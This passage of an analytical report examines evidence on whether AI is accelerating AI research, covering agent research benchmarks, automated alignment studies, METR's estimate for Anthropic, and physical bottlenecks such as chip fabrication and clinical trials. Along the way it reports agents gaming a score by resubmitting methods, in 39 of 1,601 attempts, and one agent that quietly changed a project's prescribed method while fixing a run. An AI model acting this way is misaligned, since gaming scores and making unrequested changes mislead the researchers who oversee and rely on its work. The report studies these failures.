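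This standard is strict, since a model that meets each requirement 97.4 percent of the time, with independent failures, will complete only about 66 percent of tasks with 16 requirements. But the failures weren't random. Three of the models completed about 69 percent of tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only what the request asked for and general good practice, but between 28 and 40 percent when the models also had to respect earlier decisions and the project's existing material. In one case an agent got a broken training run working again but changed parts of the method the project was meant to follow, so a researcher who missed the change would have drawn conclusions about the wrong method.

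Designing experiments and running them were among the three hardest stages of research for every model. Even the design tasks began with a request from a researcher who had already decided what the project needed next, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would have decided well.

### Open problems with a score

Anthropic has also given agents the unsolved problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't carry over cleanly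 to models of the size Anthropic sells.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model, and the agents shared their results with each other. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

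The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior a method closed on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. In all ten cases the top method also improved behavior on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on larger models.

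For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair because the people couldn't test their ideas and improve them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The tests on unseen benchmarks are therefore better evidence that the methods work than the scores the agents were trying to raise.

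A second comparison bears more directly on whether agents need human guidance. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Starting from human ideas made no difference to the final scores. But all the agents had the same literature and were trying to raise the same score, and they could drop a human idea that wasn't working. People had also already decided which behaviors mattered and built benchmarks to measure them.

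The results give some support to Naam's worry that copies of one model will all try the same things. On flattery, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic technique. Yet scores kept rising over two days while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. A lack of variety could matter more over months, once the agents had exhausted the obvious approach.

Agents that work toward a score may also cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating by their agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of this cheating produced a method that they reported, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

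In a smaller study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the behavior of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 percent on an automated audit of ten behaviors, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. A model can therefore do part of the work of training a stronger one. However, the audit covered only those ten behaviors, and improving a model's behavior is a different task from increasing its capabilities.

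### Open problems without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested how an agent does research when it has no numerical score to improve. They chose two papers that weren't yet public but had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent each paper's central question, then had one of the paper's original authors grade the agent's answer as a conference submission. One question was whether changing a language model's weights could separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to warn users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

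The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and chips for experiments. They did all the engineering, fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with ideas that the authors found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's inner workings could beat existing ones. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called that conclusion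 "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers. The AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, and each time the agents narrowed their claims or added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, but most of the other failures recurred.

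Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit something even if they had found nothing. Newer models might do better, and in pilot runs Opus 4.8 did worse without extended reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan, who predicted a slow transformation in *AI as Normal Technology*, helped design the study. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. It has released the reviews, along with the agents' full logs for one of the papers.

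A proponent can also object, as Patel might, that an AI company needs effective training methods more than original, well-written papers. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be necessary for faster AI progress. But some of the failures, such as dropping good ideas after weak tests, would harm research in any laboratory, whether or not it meant to publish.

Chen and colleagues' agents ran on the same model, Opus 4.8, so a difference in underlying ability can't explain why they succeeded and these agents didn't. Chen and colleagues' agents got a score after each half-hour of training and could try about 150 methods, for a total of about 75 hours on one chip. These agents had to judge their own results. Chen and colleagues' agents also worked in teams and competed with ideas that people had produced in a day, while these agents had to match months of human work.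 Those other differences make the comparison only suggestive, but it fits the pattern in the fixed tasks, where the largest gains also came with automatic scoring.

One crux is therefore how much of AI research a company can turn into a score. If most of it consists of making code faster, lowering loss and raising benchmark results, agents like these could soon do most of the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI safe includes many tasks too vague to check reliably, so automated work could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues add that some bad behavior may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make each test slower and more expensive.

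### Research taste

*rTaste* (2026) describes what researchers call "research taste" as the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. It cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that standard benchmarks provide little evidence about this ability because they mostly test software engineering.

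Davidson expects that AI researchers would save computing power by choosing better experiments, which is a claim about their taste. *TasteVal* (2026) treats predicting the result of an experiment as part of taste, because a researcher who can predict the result doesn't have to run the experiment.

On one view, humans will still supply research taste, because an AI can't easily practice on projects that take months and many chips. Kirgis and colleagues' results fit this view, since their agents had reasonable ideas but couldn't tell which deserved more effort. In the tests for *rTaste*, agents proposed experiments based on a recent paper and predicted the outcomes. They were less good at judging their own proposals.

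Anthropic argues that progress would speed up a great deal even if this view were right. It says most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that choosing directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. People could then steer far more research than before. Anthropic calls the result "compounding acceleration", but the work left to people would still limit the speedup. If they kept 5 percent of the work and did it at their old pace, research could go at most 20 times faster.

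The other view is that taste is the next skill AI will learn. Anthropic compares it to explaining jokes, which models once did badly and later did well. To test this, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, had the better suggestion 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

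But Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that did better than the person in 64 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second would do better in 42 percent overall. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is evidence that models are improving at short-term decisions, but it doesn't show that they make them better than researchers do. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than choosing a year's research.

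Other evidence suggests that AI can learn to choose among ideas. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used language models to decide which of an agent's proposed solutions were worth running. This raised the agent's average score on a set of machine learning research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. The average rose to 0.729 when the language model could run small pilot experiments before deciding. Both gains are modest, and the second came partly from the computing power used for the pilots, not from better judgment alone.

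To improve taste by reinforcement learning, a company would need a reliable way to grade research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might provide one, because the reviewers identified faults in the agents' papers that the agents couldn't fix. If AI can recognize good research before it can produce it, a company could use the reviews as a training signal. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The reviewers would also have to recognize good papers, which this study didn't test.

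## Measurements from inside AI companies

Only AI companies have the records that might show how much faster they progress because their staff use AI, and they publish little of this data. Tests on fixed tasks can't measure this effect. METR's November 2026 report draws on such records and found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures about themselves, but these are harder to interpret.

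### What METR could examine

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The information they received included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, the amount of code teams wrote and the cost of running AI agents, according to METR's list, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, within an agreed scope that excluded especially sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring AI's effect on research met often with METR's team, collected data for it and commented on its analysis.

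This was far more than outsiders usually see, but nearly all of it came through Anthropic. The company refused a few data requests, and METR described its "pipeline of information" as relatively narrow, according to The Indian Express. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

Anthropic could heavily redact METR's report of about 100 pages because it had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

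Mowshowitz infers that the public figures are only the part of the case METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations are very unsure how to fit it together. That passage appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text.

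### A steeper line

METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. When a company's models improve at a constant pace, their scores on such an index form roughly a straight line over time. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

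METR's own judgment is less precise than the interval. Most of the team think the pace has roughly doubled but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and some members disagreed. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. This limit is serious because AI agents have done their best research where a computer could score every attempt.

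METR also acknowledges that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If its normal pace was 20 percent higher than the baseline METR used, the acceleration would be a factor of about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

In the spring of 2026, the case for a steeper line rested mostly on one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a line through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of extra progress, but the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only a point above it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that Mythos Preview might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might just have caught up with its rivals. He also suggested that the company had used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring some gains forward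 without speeding up later progress.

Anthropic has since trained three more models, known as Models 2, 3 and 4, which it finished between July and October but hasn't released. Its safety report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out.

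He is probably right about the single jump. But three models that one company trained within a few months aren't independent tests, because a method that improved one probably went into the next.

The AECI may also miss some of the progress that matters most to an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, which he equates to about a month of progress. Yet Model 2 improved a great deal on a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic didn't try to give general skills to a model it meant only for internal use. METR also lists evidence that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in practical effects.

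### How much of the change AI caused

METR estimates that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. It thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

Combining the two estimates gives a rough figure for Anthropic's pace without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the rise, the pace without AI would be about 1.18. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast with AI as without it.

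Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already passed the doubling that it calls a "dramatic acceleration". METR's central figures put the total acceleration close to a doubling, but AI's contribution well short of a doubling. If the total acceleration were threefold, the top of METR's range, AI's contribution alone would be just over a doubling.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A figure of 1.6 would be consistent with that. But in a separate review of the report, published the same day as its main findings, METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had seen a private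 version and other internal data.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Steady growth in compute helped produce the earlier straight-line trend, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. Suppose the AECI has the same scale as the public index, on which each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points. Going from 13.6 points a year to about 26 would then take nearly three extra doublings a year, or almost seven times as much compute by the end of the year as the old trend would have given. METR could hardly have missed that in Anthropic's records. Todd's explanation may still hold for Mythos Preview alone, but it can't account for the whole year's acceleration.

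Other causes are possible, since a company can also hire more people, run more experiments, buy better data or find one unusually productive method. METR admits that it may have given such factors too little weight. Employees told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. They know how they use AI, but they can't observe how fast the company would have moved without it. The 80 percent figure is an informed judgment rather than the result of a controlled test, which would require whole teams to give up AI for months.

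### Why the public index looks steadier

The public version of the index shows no sign of a doubling in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data it had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and became widespread after late 2024. Progress had therefore already sped up once because people found a better method. In Epoch AI's later figures, which run to the start of September 2026, the best public score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

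Unreleased models could explain part of the difference. A model enters the public index only when people outside the company can use it, so the index falls further behind internal progress if companies wait longer to release their best models. Suppose a company's internal models improve by 20 points a year, and the delay before release grows from one month to four during that year. The index would capture only nine months of that progress and rise by 15 points.

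Another difference is that the public trend follows whichever company is ahead, while METR measured only Anthropic, which can gain points faster than the leader just by catching up. If Anthropic started the year five points behind and drew level while the leader gained 14, it would gain 19 points, about 1.4 times the leader's pace, without any acceleration in the field as a whole. But catching up can't easily explain a gain of 26 points, because Anthropic would have had to start about 12 points behind. That is most of a year's progress, and recent leads have typically lasted weeks.

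The choice of benchmarks also matters. Anthropic may have picked tests that are better at separating its newest models, which would make the AECI a more sensitive measure than the public index. Or it may have picked tests that resemble what it trains those models to do, in which case the AECI would overstate their progress.

Later releases should help settle this. If Anthropic is gaining 26 points a year and everyone else 14, it will either lead by about 12 points within a year or keep models of that strength to itself. If its rivals have sped up too, the public index should rise faster once their newer models come out. If the index keeps rising at the same rate through several more releases, that would suggest the acceleration was largely confined to Anthropic's own tests.

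### Research that AI leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so they may share the blind spots of the systems they rated.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The projection depends heavily on the choice of curve. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100 percent in about February 2028. If it instead starts from 1 percent and follows the S-shaped curve common in the spread of new technologies, it passes 90 percent in about February 2027. Another S-shaped curve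 fits the same two points but levels off at 40 percent.

If the 26 percent figure is correct, and the work Claude leads took no human time while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimates imply 1.6, so much of AI's effect would have to come from help with work that people still lead. This fits what Anthropic's employees told METR.

The share can also rise without AI replacing anyone. Suppose researchers lead 100 projects and Claude takes on 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done. If the index weights all projects equally, Claude now leads 26 percent of the research. Some of the extra projects may be valuable, but researchers still lead all the work they led before.

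Naam finds OpenAI's records less impressive because the length of research task its models could reliably complete without help stayed flat through July 2026. If better models were already taking over research, he could reasonably expect that length to have increased somewhat.

Harder assignments could hide that improvement, though. Suppose an old model succeeded on 80 percent of the tasks people gave it. Its successor succeeds on 90 percent of those tasks and 70 percent of an equal number that people used to do themselves. The overall rate is still 80 percent, although the new model is more capable and completes twice as many tasks. Naam's reading would be much stronger if OpenAI had given each new model the same tasks. The same problem affects Anthropic's index, where it could raise the figure instead of keeping it flat.

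### What employees say about their own speed

The largest numbers come from asking employees how much AI helps them. The table compares their answers with estimates of the effect on the whole company.

| Time | Employees' estimate of their own speed-up | Estimated effect of AI on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | About 2 times (median), with Opus 4.6 | 1.15 to 1.2 times, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
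| Spring 2026 | About 4 times, with Mythos Preview | 1.15 to 1.2 times, according to Ryan Greenblatt, shortly before Anthropic announced the model |
| Summer 2026 | About 6 times, with Mythos 5 | Significant, but less than 2 times, according to Anthropic |
| October 2026 | About 12 times, with the best internal model | About 1.6 times, calculated from METR's central figures |

The October answers came from informal polls on Slack. METR considered them very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers, and because one person's productivity gain speeds up the whole company by less. Employees' estimates of their extra productivity also varied widely, from 30 to 700 percent in the survey about Opus 4.6.

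Greenblatt's formula for Redwood Research gives a rough way to convert such speed-ups into overall progress. If AI made everyone at Anthropic work 12 times as fast, the formula implies that overall progress would be nearly three times as fast. A company-wide speed-up of 1.6 times would require people to work only a little over three times as fast. The polls and METR's estimate are therefore compatible only if employees overstated the useful gain by a factor of nearly four, or if the formula underestimates how much a shortage of chips slows them down.

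The shift toward tasks that AI does well makes an overstatement of that size plausible. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated that AI made engineering at the leading companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, when the median employee in Anthropic's survey reported a doubling.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the value of their work, which is closer to what matters, and they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Featured Research* notes that there are reasons to be skeptical even of those gains. Anthropic's researchers have better models than most of these workers, so their gains could well be larger, but the survey does not support gains anywhere near twelvefold.

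METR (2026) had already objected in May to how Anthropic used a staff survey in its February risk report. It criticized the survey's small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By November, METR believed that such a speedup was happening.

### From lines of code to research output

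Code output is easier to measure than productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR concluded from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, provided that a line of code was worth as much as before (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

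He starts from the fact that coding is only part of the job. Suppose a researcher used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of thinking and discussion. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend all their time on thinking and discussion, get twice as much done, and need only twice as much code. Since the company merges eight times as much, people must be finding uses for extra code that don't require a matching amount of other work.

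In a more flexible model, where coding and other work each have a weight of one half and σ is 1, eight times the code gives √8 (about 2.8) times the output. If coding has a weight of one third, output doubles.

The assumption about the value of code is the weakest part, because people will write code of little value when it takes almost no effort. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the model with equal weights gives a doubling. If half of the remaining code tests ideas that turn out to be worthless, the gain falls to about 1.4. One reader of Kwa described something similar in product development, where a team that can write code more easily tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

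By Greenblatt's formula, even a true doubling of researchers' output would make the company's overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. So Kwa's result, if correct, supports METR's finding that AI has become important but doesn't account for all of the acceleration. Models also improved between the second quarter and October, and they help with work other than code.

### Whether the speed-up is compounding

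METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over about a year. The pace could have nearly doubled in October 2025 and stayed there, or it could have risen steadily from 1 to 2.8 over the year. Total progress would be the same in both cases, but the rate would still be rising only in the second. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, which favors a steady rise, though it also says other causes played a large role at the start.

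Mowshowitz reads the results as a warning that, on a naive extrapolation, AI could reach fully autonomous self-improvement in less than a year. He cites METR, which saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in, and it isn't confident in its current view.

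A skeptic can accept all of that, because progress can continue without accelerating. METR's finding also doesn't test what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, since Anthropic expects to keep adding them. The finding bears more on whether the company will keep improving its models next year than on whether a software intelligence explosion is possible.

The report does count against more confident skeptics, who thought AI couldn't yet speed up a leading company much because research has diminishing returns and AI progress has depended heavily on growing compute. METR itself thought a clear acceleration would be surprising for the same two reasons. These skeptics now have to attribute the result to Anthropic's choice of tests, a slow baseline or some other cause. A combination of these could still explain it, since METR's range begins at 1.3. The result is less of a problem for skeptics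 who expected a burst of progress that later fades, because they would predict a doubling followed by a plateau.

McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic planned to publish in the coming weeks an analysis of the speed of its progress, including where it stands against its safety policy. Quarterly growth rates, shown alongside growth in staff and experimental compute, would help far more than another yearly average. If the rate kept rising while those inputs grew no faster than before, the acceleration would be hard to describe as a one-time gain.

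## Evidence on how far physical experiments set the pace

Skeptics raise two objections about the physical world that people often merge. The hardware objection is that AI can't keep improving without new chips, factories and power plants. Anthropic's models improved faster while the company was also adding chips, and chips come from factories that take years to build. The experiment objection is that an AI, however capable, can't learn much about the world or change it faster than experiments run. If only the experiment objection holds, software could still improve quickly inside a data center while medicine and manufacturing lagged by years.

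### Chips, factories and power

Google took 15 months to design its first AI chip, the TPU, have it manufactured and deploy it in data centers, which was fast for a new chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, says an advanced chip can take 14 to 20 weeks to make and about six more to package and test. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Adding power supply can take even longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 typically took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation.

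A software loop avoids these delays for a while because only training holds it up. In the three and a half years that TSMC needed in Arizona, a company that took three months to train each leading model could train 14 in a row. Whether that is enough for an explosion depends on how fast software improves. If software efficiency tripled every year, a thousandfold gain would take more than six years, and new factories would matter a great deal. If progress were ten times as fast throughout, the same gain would take about seven and a half months, too little time to finish a factory. But that would also leave time for only two full training runs, so much of the gain would have to come from shorter runs or from adjusting finished models.

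The hardware objection therefore applies more to how long a software explosion could last than to whether one could start, unless software research needs ever more chips for its experiments.

The chip technology loop uses existing factories, so it avoids the years needed to build new ones. But even if AI designed each chip instantly, manufacturing and testing would still take 20 to 26 weeks per generation. Forethought thinks that chips could improve about a hundredfold with current manufacturing methods, and that further gains would require new technology. Much of the research to develop that technology needs physical experiments, and the people who do it often learn their skills from experienced practitioners rather than from written instructions.

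Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher, doubts that AI could pick up those skills quickly. He told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, it would take months to gather enough data to begin, and the first attempt to learn from it wouldn't work. Both his view and Forethought's suggestion that AI might shorten the delays are guesses. Some delays can clearly be shortened. Elon Musk's xAI says it built the first stage of its Colossus data center in 122 days, using an existing factory building and gas turbines parked outside, so part of the usual wait for power comes from queues and permits. The months it takes to manufacture a chip are harder to cut, because hundreds of steps have to happen in order.

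### Kelly's criticism of "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, gave the experiment objection its best-known form in *Thinkism* (2008). He accepted that a machine smarter than people might well appear by 2045, but he thought not much would happen the next day.

Kelly was answering a scenario, published by believers in a sudden takeoff, in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and solves protein folding for artificial proteins a few hours later. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later FedEx delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". He said that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider, and that nobody could work out how cells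 age by reading every paper on the subject, because the data that would settle it don't exist yet. Thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism, he argued, so experiments on living things would still take days, months or years.

Kelly expected simulations to help, but he pointed out that people have to check them against the real thing, which moves at its own speed. A reader replied that when researchers have a good enough model of some part of the world, experimenting on the model is a kind of thinking. The two positions are compatible, because a simulation saves a lot of time if researchers can check it once and then use it on thousands of new questions, but very little if each question needs its own check.

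Some physical processes are also much faster than others. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that smaller machines can generally work faster. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, while many human cells need about a day. An AI that could choose its experiments would therefore prefer to work with molecules and bacteria rather than mice and patients. This weakens Kelly's argument when applied to some technologies, though we can infer little from a molecular machine's speed about how long it takes to learn to build one.

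### Amodei's estimate for biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, tries to quantify how much physical experiments limit progress. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, by which an air force with too few planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He asks how much greater intelligence helps with a task, and what else becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful. In biology, he names the speed of the physical world, the shortage of good data and the complexity of living things. Clinical trials add legal and bureaucratic delays.

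He still expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He argues that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing system CRISPR. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could find such tools at least ten times as fast, because the same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, often on small budgets. He also thinks many of the discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone used it for general gene editing.

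The CRISPR example is less clear than he suggests. Researchers noticed the odd repeats in 1987, but they didn't discover that the sequences between them matched viruses until 2005, after laboratories had sequenced enough viral DNA to compare. Even a cleverer biologist in 1990 would have had to wait for that data, which accounts for part of the 25 years.

Amodei is very skeptical about getting a century of progress in one year. He argues that experiments take time and that researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. If an animal experiment takes three months, researchers can run four in sequence in a year and forty in a decade. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, since many laboratories can work at once, so his limit applies more to experiments that must run in sequence than to the total amount of science.

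He runs an AI company and has an interest in making large promises, but here he sides partly with the skeptics. In a footnote, he predicts that AI will help create more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the same shortages will limit what the smarter AI can do. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, again allows that the physical world's response time may hold back an AI that works 10 to 100 times faster than people. Proponents can object that his estimate assumes AI near the level of the best human scientists. A far more capable system might need fewer repetitions, though how many fewer is an empirical question.

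### Fifty years of data behind AlphaFold

The scenario Kelly mocked came partly true. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. A prediction usually took minutes or hours, while a measurement could take months or years.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in a few weeks, but on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories around the world had measured and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. Collecting those structures took decades, nearly all of them before DeepMind started. If each structure took one person a month, which is probably an underestimate, the archive represents about 14,000 person-years of work.

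Kelly was right that the answer required a great deal of experimental data, but the data didn't have to cover every protein. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories adding about 14,000 structures a year would need over 14,000 years to measure that many. The predictions vary in quality and don't replace measurement where a small detail matters, as it often does in drug design. Amodei treats AlphaFold, a narrow tool, as a proof of principle. It would support a broader claim if other fields had equally large and clean data archives, but he concedes that biology usually lacks them.

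Claude has since used tools of this kind on its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Protein engineers have historically needed months per target to design one from scratch. The models ran existing design and folding programs in a 48-hour session. In one mode, they had up to 12,500 hours of Nvidia H100 time, equivalent to about 260 chips running throughout the session.

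In laboratory tests reported in Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, more than 20 percent of designs worked across 15 targets, but the rate ranged from 90 percent on some targets to zero on others. If every design had a 20 percent chance of working, a laboratory that tested 20 at once would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that worked, so one round of testing would usually be enough. But when every design for a target fails, the laboratory finds out only after waiting for the results, and then somebody has to start again.

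### Drugs that still need patients

Designing a molecule that binds to its target is only an early step in making a medicine. Rentosertib, a treatment for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with, and had a candidate after about 18 months. The first results on whether it helped patients came in late 2024, roughly five years after the project began. Insilico and its collaborators reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 milliliters more air on average than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less.

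The trial was small, and larger ones have to follow. If AI had produced the candidate instantly, the project would have reached the same point in about three and a half years instead of five, or 1.4 times as fast. Faster thinking alone would have saved less, because chemists spent part of the 18 months making and testing molecules.

AI could also save time by choosing drugs that fail less often. A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase I, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In Phase II, which tests for signs that a drug works, about 40 percent had succeeded, close to the industry average. Only ten drugs had completed Phase II, so that figure could change a lot. The results so far suggest that AI has become good at making safe,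 drug-like molecules but hasn't yet shown that it can pick the right biological target.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Sample-size calculations support this. If half of untreated patients recover, a standard trial needs about 385 people per group to detect a drug that raises recovery to 60 percent, but fewer than 20 per group to detect one that raises it to 90 percent. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks they could have approved them in about two.

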